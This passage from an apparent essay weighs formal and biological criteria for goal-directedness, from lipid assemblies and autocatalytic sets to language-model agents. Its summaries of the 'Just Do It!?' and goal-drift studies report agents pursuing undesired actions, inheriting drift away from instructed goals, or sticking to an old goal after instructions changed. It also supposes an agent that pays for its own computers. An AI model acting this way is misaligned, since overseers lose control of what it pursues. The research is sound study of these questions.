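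### When does a goal make a difference?

The test for a causally effective goal is to change the organization behind it and see whether later events change. This test follows the philosopher James Woodward, who argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must affect the second thing only through the first. Suppose an experimenter breaks up a lipid assembly by heating the water and then finds that fewer lipids gather. The heat itself may have kept them apart, so this experiment can't show how much the assembly mattered.

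A common objection is that the molecules cause everything that happens in a lipid assembly. Each lipid joins a cluster because of the forces between it and nearby molecules. If physics accounts for every such event, there seems to be nothing left for the organization to cause, let alone for a goal to cause. Jaegwon Kim raised a similar problem about whether mental states can cause anything that brain states don't already cause.

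Two interventions help answer the objection. Suppose a dish contains two catalysts, A and B, that speed up each other's production just enough to replace what breaks down. First, an experimenter puts a barrier between them that lets the raw materials through but keeps A and B apart. The dish starts with the same molecules in the same amounts, but both catalysts now dwindle. Next, in an undivided dish, the experimenter swaps every molecule of A for another molecule of A, and the amounts of both catalysts hold steady as before. The outcome therefore depends on whether A and B can reach each other, not on which individual molecules of each are present.

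The barrier also changes the paths of individual molecules, and an organization can't change unless something physical does. But most changes to the molecules' exact positions make no difference to whether the catalysts survive, and a description of the organization picks out the ones that do. The organization acts through the molecules as the shape of a key acts through its metal.

This doesn't show that the organization is a goal, since the marble's bowl would pass the same test. But if there are other reasons to attribute a goal to a system, its being made of molecules is no reason to deny that the goal has effects. How far those effects reach depends on how long the organization lasts and how much of it reappears in offspring.

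### The effects of lasting longer

Durability can have effects without inheritance. Suppose two kinds of lipid assembly form by chance in the same pool, alike except that the parts of one kind help to hold each other in place. Assemblies of this kind fail at a rate of 0.05 per hour, and the others at 0.10 per hour. If these rates stay constant and no assembly reproduces, the fraction left after t hours is e^(−0.05t) for the first kind and e^(−0.10t) for the second.

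| Hours | Left with cooperation | Left without cooperation | Cooperating survivors that would otherwise have failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| 20 | 37% | 14% | 63% |
| 60 | 5% | 0.2% | 95% |

The last column assumes that cooperation never causes the failure of an assembly that would have survived without it.

Cooperation therefore changes the mix of assemblies. If both kinds keep forming equally often, the cooperating ones will eventually make up two thirds of the total, because they last twice as long on average. They can also affect the pool for longer, for instance by holding molecules that would otherwise drift away.

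But improvements don't accumulate from one assembly to the next. Suppose a cooperating assembly happens to take in a molecule that lowers its failure rate to 0.04 an hour. It now lasts 25 hours on average instead of 20, and it might acquire a second useful molecule in that time. When it falls apart, any improvements disappear with it, and the next assembly to form by chance starts again at 0.05. The kind of sharing that Gabora and Steel describe could save an improvement by spreading it to other assemblies, but it would also spread harmful molecules.

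Durability alone can satisfy Wright's formula, on which something has a function if it is there because of what it does. After 20 hours, cooperation is still there in most of the surviving assemblies because it kept them from failing, though this doesn't explain how it first arose. The explanation gets stronger with time. After one hour, only one in twenty surviving cooperators owes its survival to cooperation, so it would be odd to say that cooperation is generally there because of what it does.

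But the boulder that holds itself in place by slowing a stream also satisfies the formula, so satisfying it isn't enough for a goal. Under accounts that require selection among reproducing ancestors, the cooperation would have no function, however long it lasted. It could have one under the versions that accept differences in persistence, since some assemblies in the pool persist longer than others.

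### The effects of passing an advantage on

Heritability is the degree to which differences between parent systems reappear in their offspring. In the four-lipid example, the chemistry pulls every assembly back toward the same balanced mixture, so the differences between assemblies shrink with each generation. A second constructed example shows how much selection can achieve despite this.

Let a be the average advantage of a population over the mixture that the chemistry favors, measured at the start of a generation. The advantage might be better retention of useful molecules. In each generation, selection raises the average among those that reproduce by an amount S, and their offspring keep a fraction h of the total. So

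next a = h(a + S)

The advantage stops growing when the loss in each generation equals what selection adds. Setting the next a equal to the present one gives

a = hS/(1 − h)

| Generations of selection | Advantage when h = 0.2 | Advantage when h = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20S | 0.90S |
| 2 | 0.24S | 1.71S |
| 10 | 0.25S | 5.86S |
| 50 | 0.25S | 8.95S |
| Limit | 0.25S | 9S |

Copying accuracy matters so much in GARD because a small increase in h can greatly increase the lasting advantage from selection. When h is 0.2, selection has nearly all its effect within two generations. Raising h to 0.9 lets improvements build on earlier ones for dozens of generations and makes the lasting advantage 36 times as large. In the four-lipid example, increasing β from 10 to 100 raises h from 0.82 to 0.97, which would raise the lasting advantage from about 4.6S to 37S.

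The formula also gives the effect of a single intervention on later generations. If someone improves a parent's organization by one unit, its offspring are better by h units on average, their offspring by h², and so on. The total effect over all later generations is h/(1 − h), which is 0.25 for h = 0.2 and 9 for h = 0.9. After two generations, 4 percent of the improvement remains when h = 0.2 and 81 percent when h = 0.9.

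The calculation resembles the breeder's equation, R = h²S, which farmers and biologists use to predict the results of selective breeding. R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, and h² is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from the additive effects of genes. But the breeder's equation measures each gain from the population's current average. A herd keeps the gains of earlier generations because the genes that produced them remain common after selection stops. With h² = 0.2 and the same S each time, 20 generations of breeding produce a gain of 4S, and the gain continues to grow as long as there is useful genetic variation. In the chemical model, the whole accumulated advantage shrinks toward a fixed baseline each generation, so 20 generations at h = 0.2 leave an advantage of only 0.25S.

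Real chemistry might not meet several of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that h is the same for large and small advantages, that the population is large enough for chance to average out, and that new variation keeps arising, since selection can't go on adding S once all the assemblies are alike. It also assumes a fixed baseline, which may be wrong because a compartment that gains a new core has a new mixture to return to. The compartment can keep the resulting advantage almost in full until it loses the core. Selection could then move a population beyond the limit for a single baseline, but only as often as useful new cores appear.

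Recent work on synthetic replicators comes closer to this kind of effect in the laboratory. In *Selection for photocatalytic function through Darwinian evolution of synthetic self-replicators*, Liu, Markovitch and colleagues (2024) placed self-replicating molecules in a flow reactor, where the molecules had to replicate fast enough to make up for the outflow. Some mutants were better at activating a cofactor that uses light to produce a reactive form of oxygen, which speeds up the conversion of building blocks into the material from which the replicators form. Selection favored these mutants, so what the molecules did affected which kinds of molecules came later.

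A durable organization can change what exists while it lasts, but if it also reappears in offspring, it can change what later systems are like after the original has gone. This second effect has no natural threshold, because hS/(1 − h) rises smoothly from zero as h increases. When h is low, though, nearly all of the difference a goal makes is over within a generation or two.

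## A trained AI agent judged by criteria for agency

A lipid assembly helps to hold itself together but passes on very little. Developers can copy an AI agent exactly, and it can work on a task for hours, but it does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on. AI researchers have proposed formal criteria for agency that don't mention metabolism or membranes, so they can apply to both a computer program and a mixture of molecules.

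The agents discussed here are built around a language model, a neural network that has learned to produce text from a very large number of examples. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights, which developers usually leave unchanged once people start using the model. To make an agent, developers add software that turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a program, and returns the results to the model as text. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behavior do. A system that meets one of these looser conditions may still lack much of what people ordinarily mean by having a goal.

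### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of predicting what a system will do. A device description is a rule that goes straight from inputs to outputs. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. If the two are equally likely at the start, then after some behavior

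P(agent) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to that behavior, and D is the same for the device descriptions. In the most general version, each extra bit in a description halves its weight, so simpler descriptions count for more.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing four colored balloons. A device's next move depends on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. That makes 24 combinations with four possible responses to each, or about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent has only four possible goals, one per balloon. Suppose the triangle's path takes it through five of the combinations, and every move is the only best one for reaching the red balloon. If we ignore mistakes, a device chosen at random has one chance in 1,024 of producing this path, and an agent with a goal chosen at random has one in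 four. The odds are 256 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. If it had followed a wall past all the balloons, its path would not have fit any of the goals, and the device description would have been more likely.

A falling stone is a device by this criterion, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "switch on when it's too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 degrees". The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves directly counts as an agent, because listing its weights would take far longer than stating its goal, which is to win.

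The answer depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power, as Orseau and colleagues intend. An observer with unlimited computing power could also include goal-seeking programs among the devices. Describing an agent as a device would then require at most a fixed number of extra bits, so the distinction between agents and devices would be much weaker.

### What if the action had a different effect?

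Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so the goal of stopping the water predicts its size very well. But the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They also point out that the description of a single two-way choice is already so short that naming a goal can't shorten it.

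Their own criterion is that an agent would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares. It ends up where it meant to go 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left the rest. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability

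0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time, these figures swap. They also swap if the ice changes so that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 percent of the time. A mouse that learns about either change, perhaps through repeated trials, and starts heading left is an agent by this criterion. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right is not, even though it got just as much cheese before the change.

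A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The training process adapts to what actions do, but the finished policy usually doesn't. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This resembles the selected-effects account of function.

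### How much a goal helps to predict behavior

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) again use prediction, but they give the system a score instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. They start with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. For each level of success the system could have, they find the most random policy that achieves it. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

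For a single two-way choice that the system gets right with probability q, this comes to

score = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + ln 2

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms.

| Share of correct choices | Score in nats |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A score of 0.37 is weak evidence from one choice, but the evidence accumulates over repeated choices. If a mouse goes to the cheese in nine of ten choices, the hypothesis that it is seeking the cheese makes that record about 40 times as probable as random movement does. A mouse that goes to the cheese in only one of ten choices also scores 0.37, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

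The maximum score for one choice is the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four. This makes it hard to compare systems that have different numbers of options. When nobody knows the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of them for the one that predicts best. The score then depends heavily on the class, because if it includes a function that rewards whatever the system happens to do, any completely predictable system gets the maximum score.

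### The choice of a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can decide whether a system has agency without first making four choices:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which variables could be causes of its actions
- what makes a goal meaningful and not trivial
- which changes in its behavior count as adapting

Together these make up a reference frame. A thermostat illustrates the last two. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if 20 degrees were its goal, so we need a reason to dismiss that goal as trivial. A working thermostat counts as adaptive if adapting only requires responding to the temperature, but not if it requires changing the rule that connects temperature to response.

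Abel and colleagues' argument is informal, and they say a mathematical version is still to come. They show convincingly that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a frame, but it doesn't follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as they claim. A car's speed also depends on a frame, and some frames are much more useful than others. In biology, the system itself can provide a reason for choosing a boundary, as a bacterium does by making a membrane that keeps its enzymes together. A language-model agent has no such boundary. We could count only the weights as the agent, or include its instructions, its tools or even the company that retrains it.

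Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing behavior or by looking for goals inside a model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show mathematically the narrower result that a system's past behavior only sets bounds on what it will do in new surroundings, even if we assume that an internal model of the world guides it. This limits how much anyone can infer from watching a system, though goals can still be useful for prediction.

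### Do language models try as hard as they can?

A model that fails a task may be unable to do it or may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with the measure

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

For example, suppose random choices produce a tower 14 cm high on average, and a model's measuring skills would allow it to reach 18 cm. If it builds towers of 17 cm, it scores 3/4. A model with poor skills can still score 1 by making full use of them.

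In one test, models had to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but every reading had a random error of about 10 percent. The researchers first tested how accurately each model measured a block when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy. In other tests, models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, in some cases while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and Wikipedia passages interrupted the work.

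The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then measured each only once. Encouragement in the instructions helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a lasting property of the model.

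However, a low score may not mean that a model pursues goals weakly, because the test covers only the assigned goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have given the models other goals, such as keeping answers short, that conflict with careful measurement. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested, so the scores don't indicate how the best current systems would perform.

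*Just Do It!?* (2025) studies the opposite problem, "blind goal-directedness", in which agents that operate a computer pursue an assigned goal even when they shouldn't. It also separates trying from succeeding by using a language model as a judge to score both whether the agent intended the undesired action and whether it completed it.

### Signs of a goal inside a model

Okasha thought it more promising to look for an internal state that represents the goal than to rely on behavior alone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both behavior and internal states in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. It always made an optimal move in grids without obstacles, and did so 67 percent of the time in the most maze-like ones.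 Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

Some of the grids contained a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model always picked it up. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. This comes close to Kenton and colleagues' test, because picking up the key is useful only when there is a door, but the model could also see that the door was missing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

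The researchers also trained small networks to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. Using activity from before the model began to reason about its move, these networks could identify the contents of about three quarters of the cells and the approximate positions of the model and the goal. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

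It is less clear that the model uses this map to choose its moves. When the researchers altered the model's activity in a single layer, at the positions where they had read out the map, its choices didn't change. Its choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at certain other positions in the text. The experiment is good evidence that the model has information about the goal, but weaker evidence that this particular representation controls its choices.

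### Holding on to a goal

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep a goal under pressure. In a simulated investment fund, an agent had standing instructions to maximize profit but received news and messages urging it to reduce emissions instead. Newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not.

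The researchers then had other models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Although the instructions were still there, several models that had not drifted by themselves continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests. In another test, the researchers changed the standing instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while a version of Claude that reasons at length before acting was much better at switching. A record of past actions can therefore outweigh the goal in an agent's current instructions.

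METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how large a task an agent can handle by how long the task would take a skilled person. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, while Menon and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months since 2019. In March 2026 METR corrected its values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20 percent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

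These hours measure how long the tasks take humans, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon need not run for 16 hours. It also fails half of the tasks of that length. The figures suggest that agents can now follow an assigned goal through a great many steps, but they don't measure whether any goal remains when the task is over.

### Four systems compared

The following table applies the three tests to a thermostat, a chemical network, a bacterium and a language-model agent. It also gives the frame, following Abel and colleagues. The verdicts are rough applications of the definitions, not measurements.

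| System and frame | Agent or device? (Orseau and colleagues) | Adapts if its actions have new effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | How well does a goal predict it? (MacDermott and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Thermostat.** The finished device; it turns heating on or off; the goal is the temperature on the dial | Borderline | No, unless the frame includes its designers | 0.69 nats per choice if it always switches correctly |
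| **Autocatalytic set.** All the p1 and p2 in a stirred tank; they react at rates fixed by the amounts; the goal is to remain present | Device, because the rate equations already predict everything | No, because the reactions don't change when their products become harmful | Zero, because it has no alternative actions |
| **Bacterium.** One *E. coli* cell for a few minutes; it runs or tumbles; the goal is to reach food | Probably device, because a short rule predicts its tumbling better than the goal does | Mostly no, but partly yes where its energy metabolism affects its swimming | About 0.02 nats per choice if it makes the better choice 60% of the time |
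| **Language-model agent.** Fixed weights, tools and text during one task; it chooses the next action; the goal is the assigned task | Agent, because the task is far shorter to describe than the weights | Yes, for changes it can learn about from its text | Up to 1.39 nats per move if it always finds the only best of four moves |

The bacterium does surprisingly badly. Adler's mutants swim toward galactose they can't use, so they resemble the thermostat with the rewired heater. Responses through the Aer receptor are a partial exception.

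The language-model agent does much better than the fixed policies that Kenton and colleagues considered. Its weights don't change during the task either, but new information in its input text can change what it does. If someone tells it that two buttons have swapped functions, it can press the other one. The result would be different if the analysis included only the weights.

### How a lineage can adapt when its members can't

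The frame matters just as much for chemistry, because a population of assemblies may pass Kenton and colleagues' test even if every assembly in it fails. Suppose some lipid assemblies readily take in a lipid called C and others mostly keep it out. At first C makes assemblies sturdier, so those that take it in leave twice as many offspring as the others. Then the water becomes more acidic and C makes assemblies fragile, so those that keep it out leave twice as many.

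A single assembly doesn't adapt to the change. How readily it takes in C depends on the lipids already inside it, and they attract C as strongly as before. The population can adapt if the difference between the two kinds is heritable. If h is again the fraction of the difference that offspring keep, an offspring is of the same kind as its parent with probability (1 + h)/2. Selection and copying errors then settle into a balance:

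| h | Share of offspring that take in C, before the change | Share long after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 9% |

Without inheritance, the population doesn't respond. When h is 0.2 it responds slightly, and when h is 0.9 it almost completely reverses its behavior, with assemblies that keep C out becoming the majority within three generations. If C stopped affecting reproduction, both kinds would settle at 50 percent, so the population is responding to the effect of taking in C and not just to the acid.

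The lineage needs fairly reliable copying, but also occasional errors. With perfect inheritance, the assemblies that keep C out would have dwindled to almost nothing before the change, and in a finite population they would soon have disappeared.

Selection plays the role here that the designers play for the thermostat, except that nobody needs to understand or intend anything. This is good evidence that inheritance lets chemistry adapt to the consequences of what it does. It doesn't show that the lineage has a goal, since its members compete and may lack unity of purpose. Kenton and colleagues' test detects adaptation to consequences, but it doesn't establish whether the thing that adapts is an individual.

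### The case that AI has only borrowed goals

The verdicts change when the criterion is whether a system maintains itself. In *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) judge language models by the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped propose in 2009. They conclude that a language model fails the individuality condition because it doesn't produce itself through its own activity, fails the norms condition because it doesn't generate its own goals, and only partly meets the asymmetry condition because it isn't the lasting source of its interactions.

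Johannes Jaeger's *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves, whereas an algorithm gets its target from someone outside it. A cell's activity is also inseparable from the molecules it is made of, unlike software, which is kept separate from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that any agency a machine seems to have belongs to the people who made it. They ask who would evaluate whether an AI system's action had succeeded, the system or its creator. A bacterium that fails to find food suffers the consequences itself, whether or not anyone is watching. If an AI agent fails to book a flight, the person who wanted to travel is worse off, but the agent is not.

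Gabora and Bach (2024), in *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood*, make a related argument from autocatalytic networks. Current AI systems don't come into existence through interactions among their own parts, so they aren't autocatalytic. They also don't repair their own hardware. Gabora and Bach apply the same idea to minds. A person who encounters an inconsistency may keep thinking until their picture of the world is consistent again, whereas current AI systems, in their view, only respond to prompts.

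The argument about maintenance is convincing for the agents discussed here, which depend on electricity, chips and repairs that their work does nothing to provide. But Soto and Sonnenschein set a very high standard, since they think only cells have even minimal agency. Autocatalytic sets and autogens would fail it too. If we use the weaker standard that a system should help make its own parts, a pair of mutually catalytic molecules does better than the most capable language model.

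The argument about origins is less convincing. A bacterium didn't choose its receptors, and Soto and Sonnenschein themselves stress that organisms are products of a long history. If a system's goals had to originate inside it, bacteria might not have any.

AI agents also pursue some things that no person wanted them to pursue. GPT-OSS-20B collected useless keys without being told to, and the agents that took over from GPT-4o-mini drifted away from the goal in their instructions. "Borrowed" therefore doesn't describe everything these systems do. But that doesn't make these tendencies intrinsic goals, because collecting keys does nothing to maintain the model.

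### Replies from learning and from degrees

Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, since they learn from interaction to produce outputs that lead to reward. Those that also use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may be capable of acting for reasons. On this view, a system can be an agent without making its own parts.

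Critics can answer that the reward doesn't benefit the system. A bacterium without food eventually falls apart, but a program without reward keeps running or waits. Developers might delete a program that scores badly, so its success could affect its survival. But the developers would be choosing what counts as success, just as the researchers did when they kept only the droplets that glowed. Butlin's case supports agency better than it supports intrinsic goals.

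Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with several dimensions. These include how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it acts for reasons. A system can score high on some and low on others. This suits language-model agents, which can follow long plans but depend on people for nearly everything else. An improvement in planning also need not make a system more autonomous. These scores can't settle whether a system that scores near zero for self-maintenance has goals of its own, because that depends on how much self-maintenance matters.

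### Where the two kinds of criteria conflict

The formal criteria measure how a system's behavior relates to an outcome, either by how well the outcome predicts the behavior or by whether the behavior would change if its effects were different. Self-maintenance criteria measure how the behavior relates to the system that produces it. A system can score high on one set of criteria and low on the other.

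The formal tests and the self-maintenance criteria conflict most clearly over the language-model agent and the autocatalytic set. The agent can find a new way to reach an assigned outcome, but that outcome doesn't affect whether the agent continues to exist. The set makes its own molecules but has no alternative behavior when they run short. The agent therefore does better on the formal tests, and the set does better on self-maintenance. The bacterium easily meets the self-maintenance criteria but does only moderately well on the formal tests when analyzed as a single cell.

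López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, treat some of these differences as separate conditions:

- Autonomy is the regeneration of a system's own constraints.
- Goal-directedness is upkeep that favors the system's continued viability.
- Agency is control of its dealings with the surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- Open-endedness is the ability to rebuild its own possibilities and norms.

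They don't claim that every system must meet these conditions in order, but the biological form of agency they defend develops from goal-directed upkeep. A language-model agent may plan ahead, which resembles the third condition, without the upkeep that planning is supposed to serve. Such an agent wouldn't be goal-directed at all by their definition, even on a task where it scored 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure.

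An agent that earned money to pay for the computers it ran on would be a harder case. Its work would help maintain the conditions for further work, although other people would still build and repair the machines. If it did this only because of a line in its instructions, deleting that line could make it stop, whereas a cell makes its membrane without anyone's instructions. Soto and Sonnenschein think it unlikely that machines could develop intrinsic agency. Gabora and Bach think it would be difficult but might be possible to build an AI system from parts that generate and reinforce an autocatalytic structure, but that perhaps nobody should try.

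## Whether the cases show a dividing line

A language-model agent does better than an autocatalytic set on some criteria for having a goal and worse on others, so neither is simply closer to having one. The same is true of many other pairs. The ratings below are rough, and those for the autogen and the lipid assembly are based on models, not laboratory systems.

| Case | Keeps itself going | Recovers from perturbation | Has mutually dependent parts | Resists parasites | Passes on differences | Senses and acts |
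| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candle flame | Yes, while wax and air last | From a draft, not a hard puff | Almost, through the wax cup and air current | Doesn't apply | No, a new flame takes after its fuel | No |
| Autocatalytic set (p1 and p2 in a tank) | Yes, if r1 is fast enough | From a moderate loss | Yes | No | No, it has only one form | No |
| Chemical organization (in general) | Only at suitable rates | Varies | Not always | Not always | Not always | Not always |
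| Autogen | Yes, by rebuilding its shell | Yes, if substrate is nearby | Yes | Unknown | If offspring get the right catalysts | Only with the sensitive shell |
| Five RNA lineages | Only with supplied ribosomes and droplets | Partly | Partly | Coexist with them, but can die out | Yes | No |
| Lipid assembly | Yes, while lipids are available | Tends to return to certain mixtures | In some mixtures | Poorly | Weakly | No |
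| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes | Partly, for instance by cutting up viral DNA | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model agent | No | Often, during a task | No | Doesn't apply | Yes, but people make the copies | Yes |

The six features don't form a ladder, in which a system with one feature would also have all those below it. The RNA lineages inherit differences but sense nothing, and the language-model agent acts on what it senses but doesn't maintain itself. A ladder would allow only seven combinations of the features, while six unrelated yes-or-no features would allow 64.

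López-Díaz and Gershenson also reject a single ranking of all organizations. They start with a diagram of how the processes in a complete organism produce one another, then delete relations from it to get other organizations. One organization ranks below another only if deleting relations from the second gives the first. If each has a relation the other lacks, neither ranks above the other. A lower organization need not be an ancestor of a higher one, because the ranking is not a historical sequence.

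They order autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness in this partial way and allow exceptions. A virus by itself doesn't regenerate the constraints it needs, so it isn't autonomous, but inside a host it can take part in processes that resemble agency. If this is right, a dividing line would have to mark off certain combinations of features rather than a single stage that every system passes through.

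### Three kinds of sharp line

"Sharp line" can mean at least three things:

- A property is present or absent by definition.
- A measured quantity jumps when conditions change slightly.
- There was a single point in history before which nothing had goals.

None of these implies the others. A person is either over 18 or not, for example, but nothing about their body jumps on their birthday. The thresholds in the cases are of several kinds:

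| Threshold | Kind of line | What changes smoothly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A network contains a RAF | Definition | The chance of a RAF, in any finite chemistry |
| Constraints have closure | Definition | How strongly they depend on one another |
| A set of species is an organization | Definition | How large a loss it can survive |
| X can last in its tank | A bend, not a jump | The amount of X, which rises from zero |
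| p1 and p2 can last in their tank | A jump | How long they take to die out below the threshold |
| An autogen forms | A jump, according to García-Valdecasas | How much the shell leaks |
| Inheritance gives a goal lasting effects | No line | The advantage that offspring keep |
| The first organism appears | A point in history, if there was only one | Unknown |

In the tank with p1 and p2, the steady concentrations jump to zero when r1 becomes too slow. When the speed of r1 is 2, both molecules settle at a concentration of 1. As r1 is gradually slowed to about 1.31, these concentrations fall to about 0.59 for p1 and 0.35 for p2. Below that speed, no steady state contains p1 or p2, and the set dies out whatever amounts it starts with.

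Even this jump has intermediate cases. If r1 is only slightly too slow, the concentrations stay near their old levels for a while before they collapse. Bringing the speed 100 times closer to the threshold makes this delay about ten times as long. How long the set lasts therefore changes gradually, even though its eventual outcome changes abruptly, and an observer with limited time might not be able to tell a set that will collapse from a stable one.

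Blanco (2026), in *From rule-taking to rule-making chemistry*, finds a similar mixture of sharp and smooth changes. In this model, some replicators, called rule-makers, produce a substance that helps them replicate, at some cost to themselves. The others, called rule-takers, don't produce it. If the substance builds up and decays very quickly, and the cost is 0.5, the share of rule-makers y changes according to

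dy/dt = y(1 − y)(Ky − 0.5)

where K is the strength of the feedback. Rule-makers spread only if their share is above 0.5/K. When K is 0.5 or less, they die out from any mixed starting population. When K is 0.55, they can take over if they start with more than 91 percent of the population. They need more than 50 percent when K is 1, and more than 12.5 percent when K is 4. A new stable outcome therefore appears at an exact value of K, but at first almost no starting population leads to it.

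A pool's history also matters if the substance lasts. In one of Blanco's simulations, rule-makers that started at 10 percent died out when none of the substance was present but took over when there was already enough of it. Two pools with the same chemistry could therefore end up on opposite sides of the line, and others could cross it at different times, so even a sharp threshold need not correspond to a single date. The result depends on the model's assumption that the substance helps rule-makers more than rule-takers, since an equal benefit would cancel out.

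### Self-replicating programs in a soup of random code

A computer experiment outside chemistry lets us watch an abrupt change in detail. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte strings. They treated the strings as programs in a modified version of Brainfuck, a programming language with very few instructions, so most bytes did nothing. In each interaction, the computer joined two randomly chosen strings end to end and ran them as one program. The program could copy bytes and so rewrite either string, but nothing in the setup rewarded copying. The computer then separated the strings and returned them to the soup.

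Self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40 percent of 1,000 runs, so a takeover in that time was not inevitable. An epoch is a round in which every string interacts once. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses to a much smaller file than a random one. No takeover occurred in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction.

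An idealized replicator shows how abrupt a takeover can be. Suppose it always copies itself over the string it meets. After an epoch, a string is something other than a replicator only if neither member of its pair was one, so a share x of replicators becomes 1 − (1 − x)². Starting from a single copy, this gives:

| Epochs since the first copy | Share of the soup |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 12% |
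| 16 | 39% |
| 17 | 63% |
| 18 | 86% |
| 19 | 98% |

The rise from 1 percent to 99 percent takes about nine epochs. On a graph of 16,000 epochs it would look like a vertical line, but the soup passes through a series of intermediate mixtures. Real replicators sometimes fail to copy themselves, which slows the change.

A takeover is also a different event from the appearance of the first replicator. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that detects individual replicators, including those that die out before they spread. They used it to compare the soup with random programs that never interact:

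| Source of the programs | Programs tested, on average, before finding a replicator |
| --- | --- |
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Every byte equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Each byte has an even chance of being an instruction | 450,000 |
| The same, but counting the byte 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |

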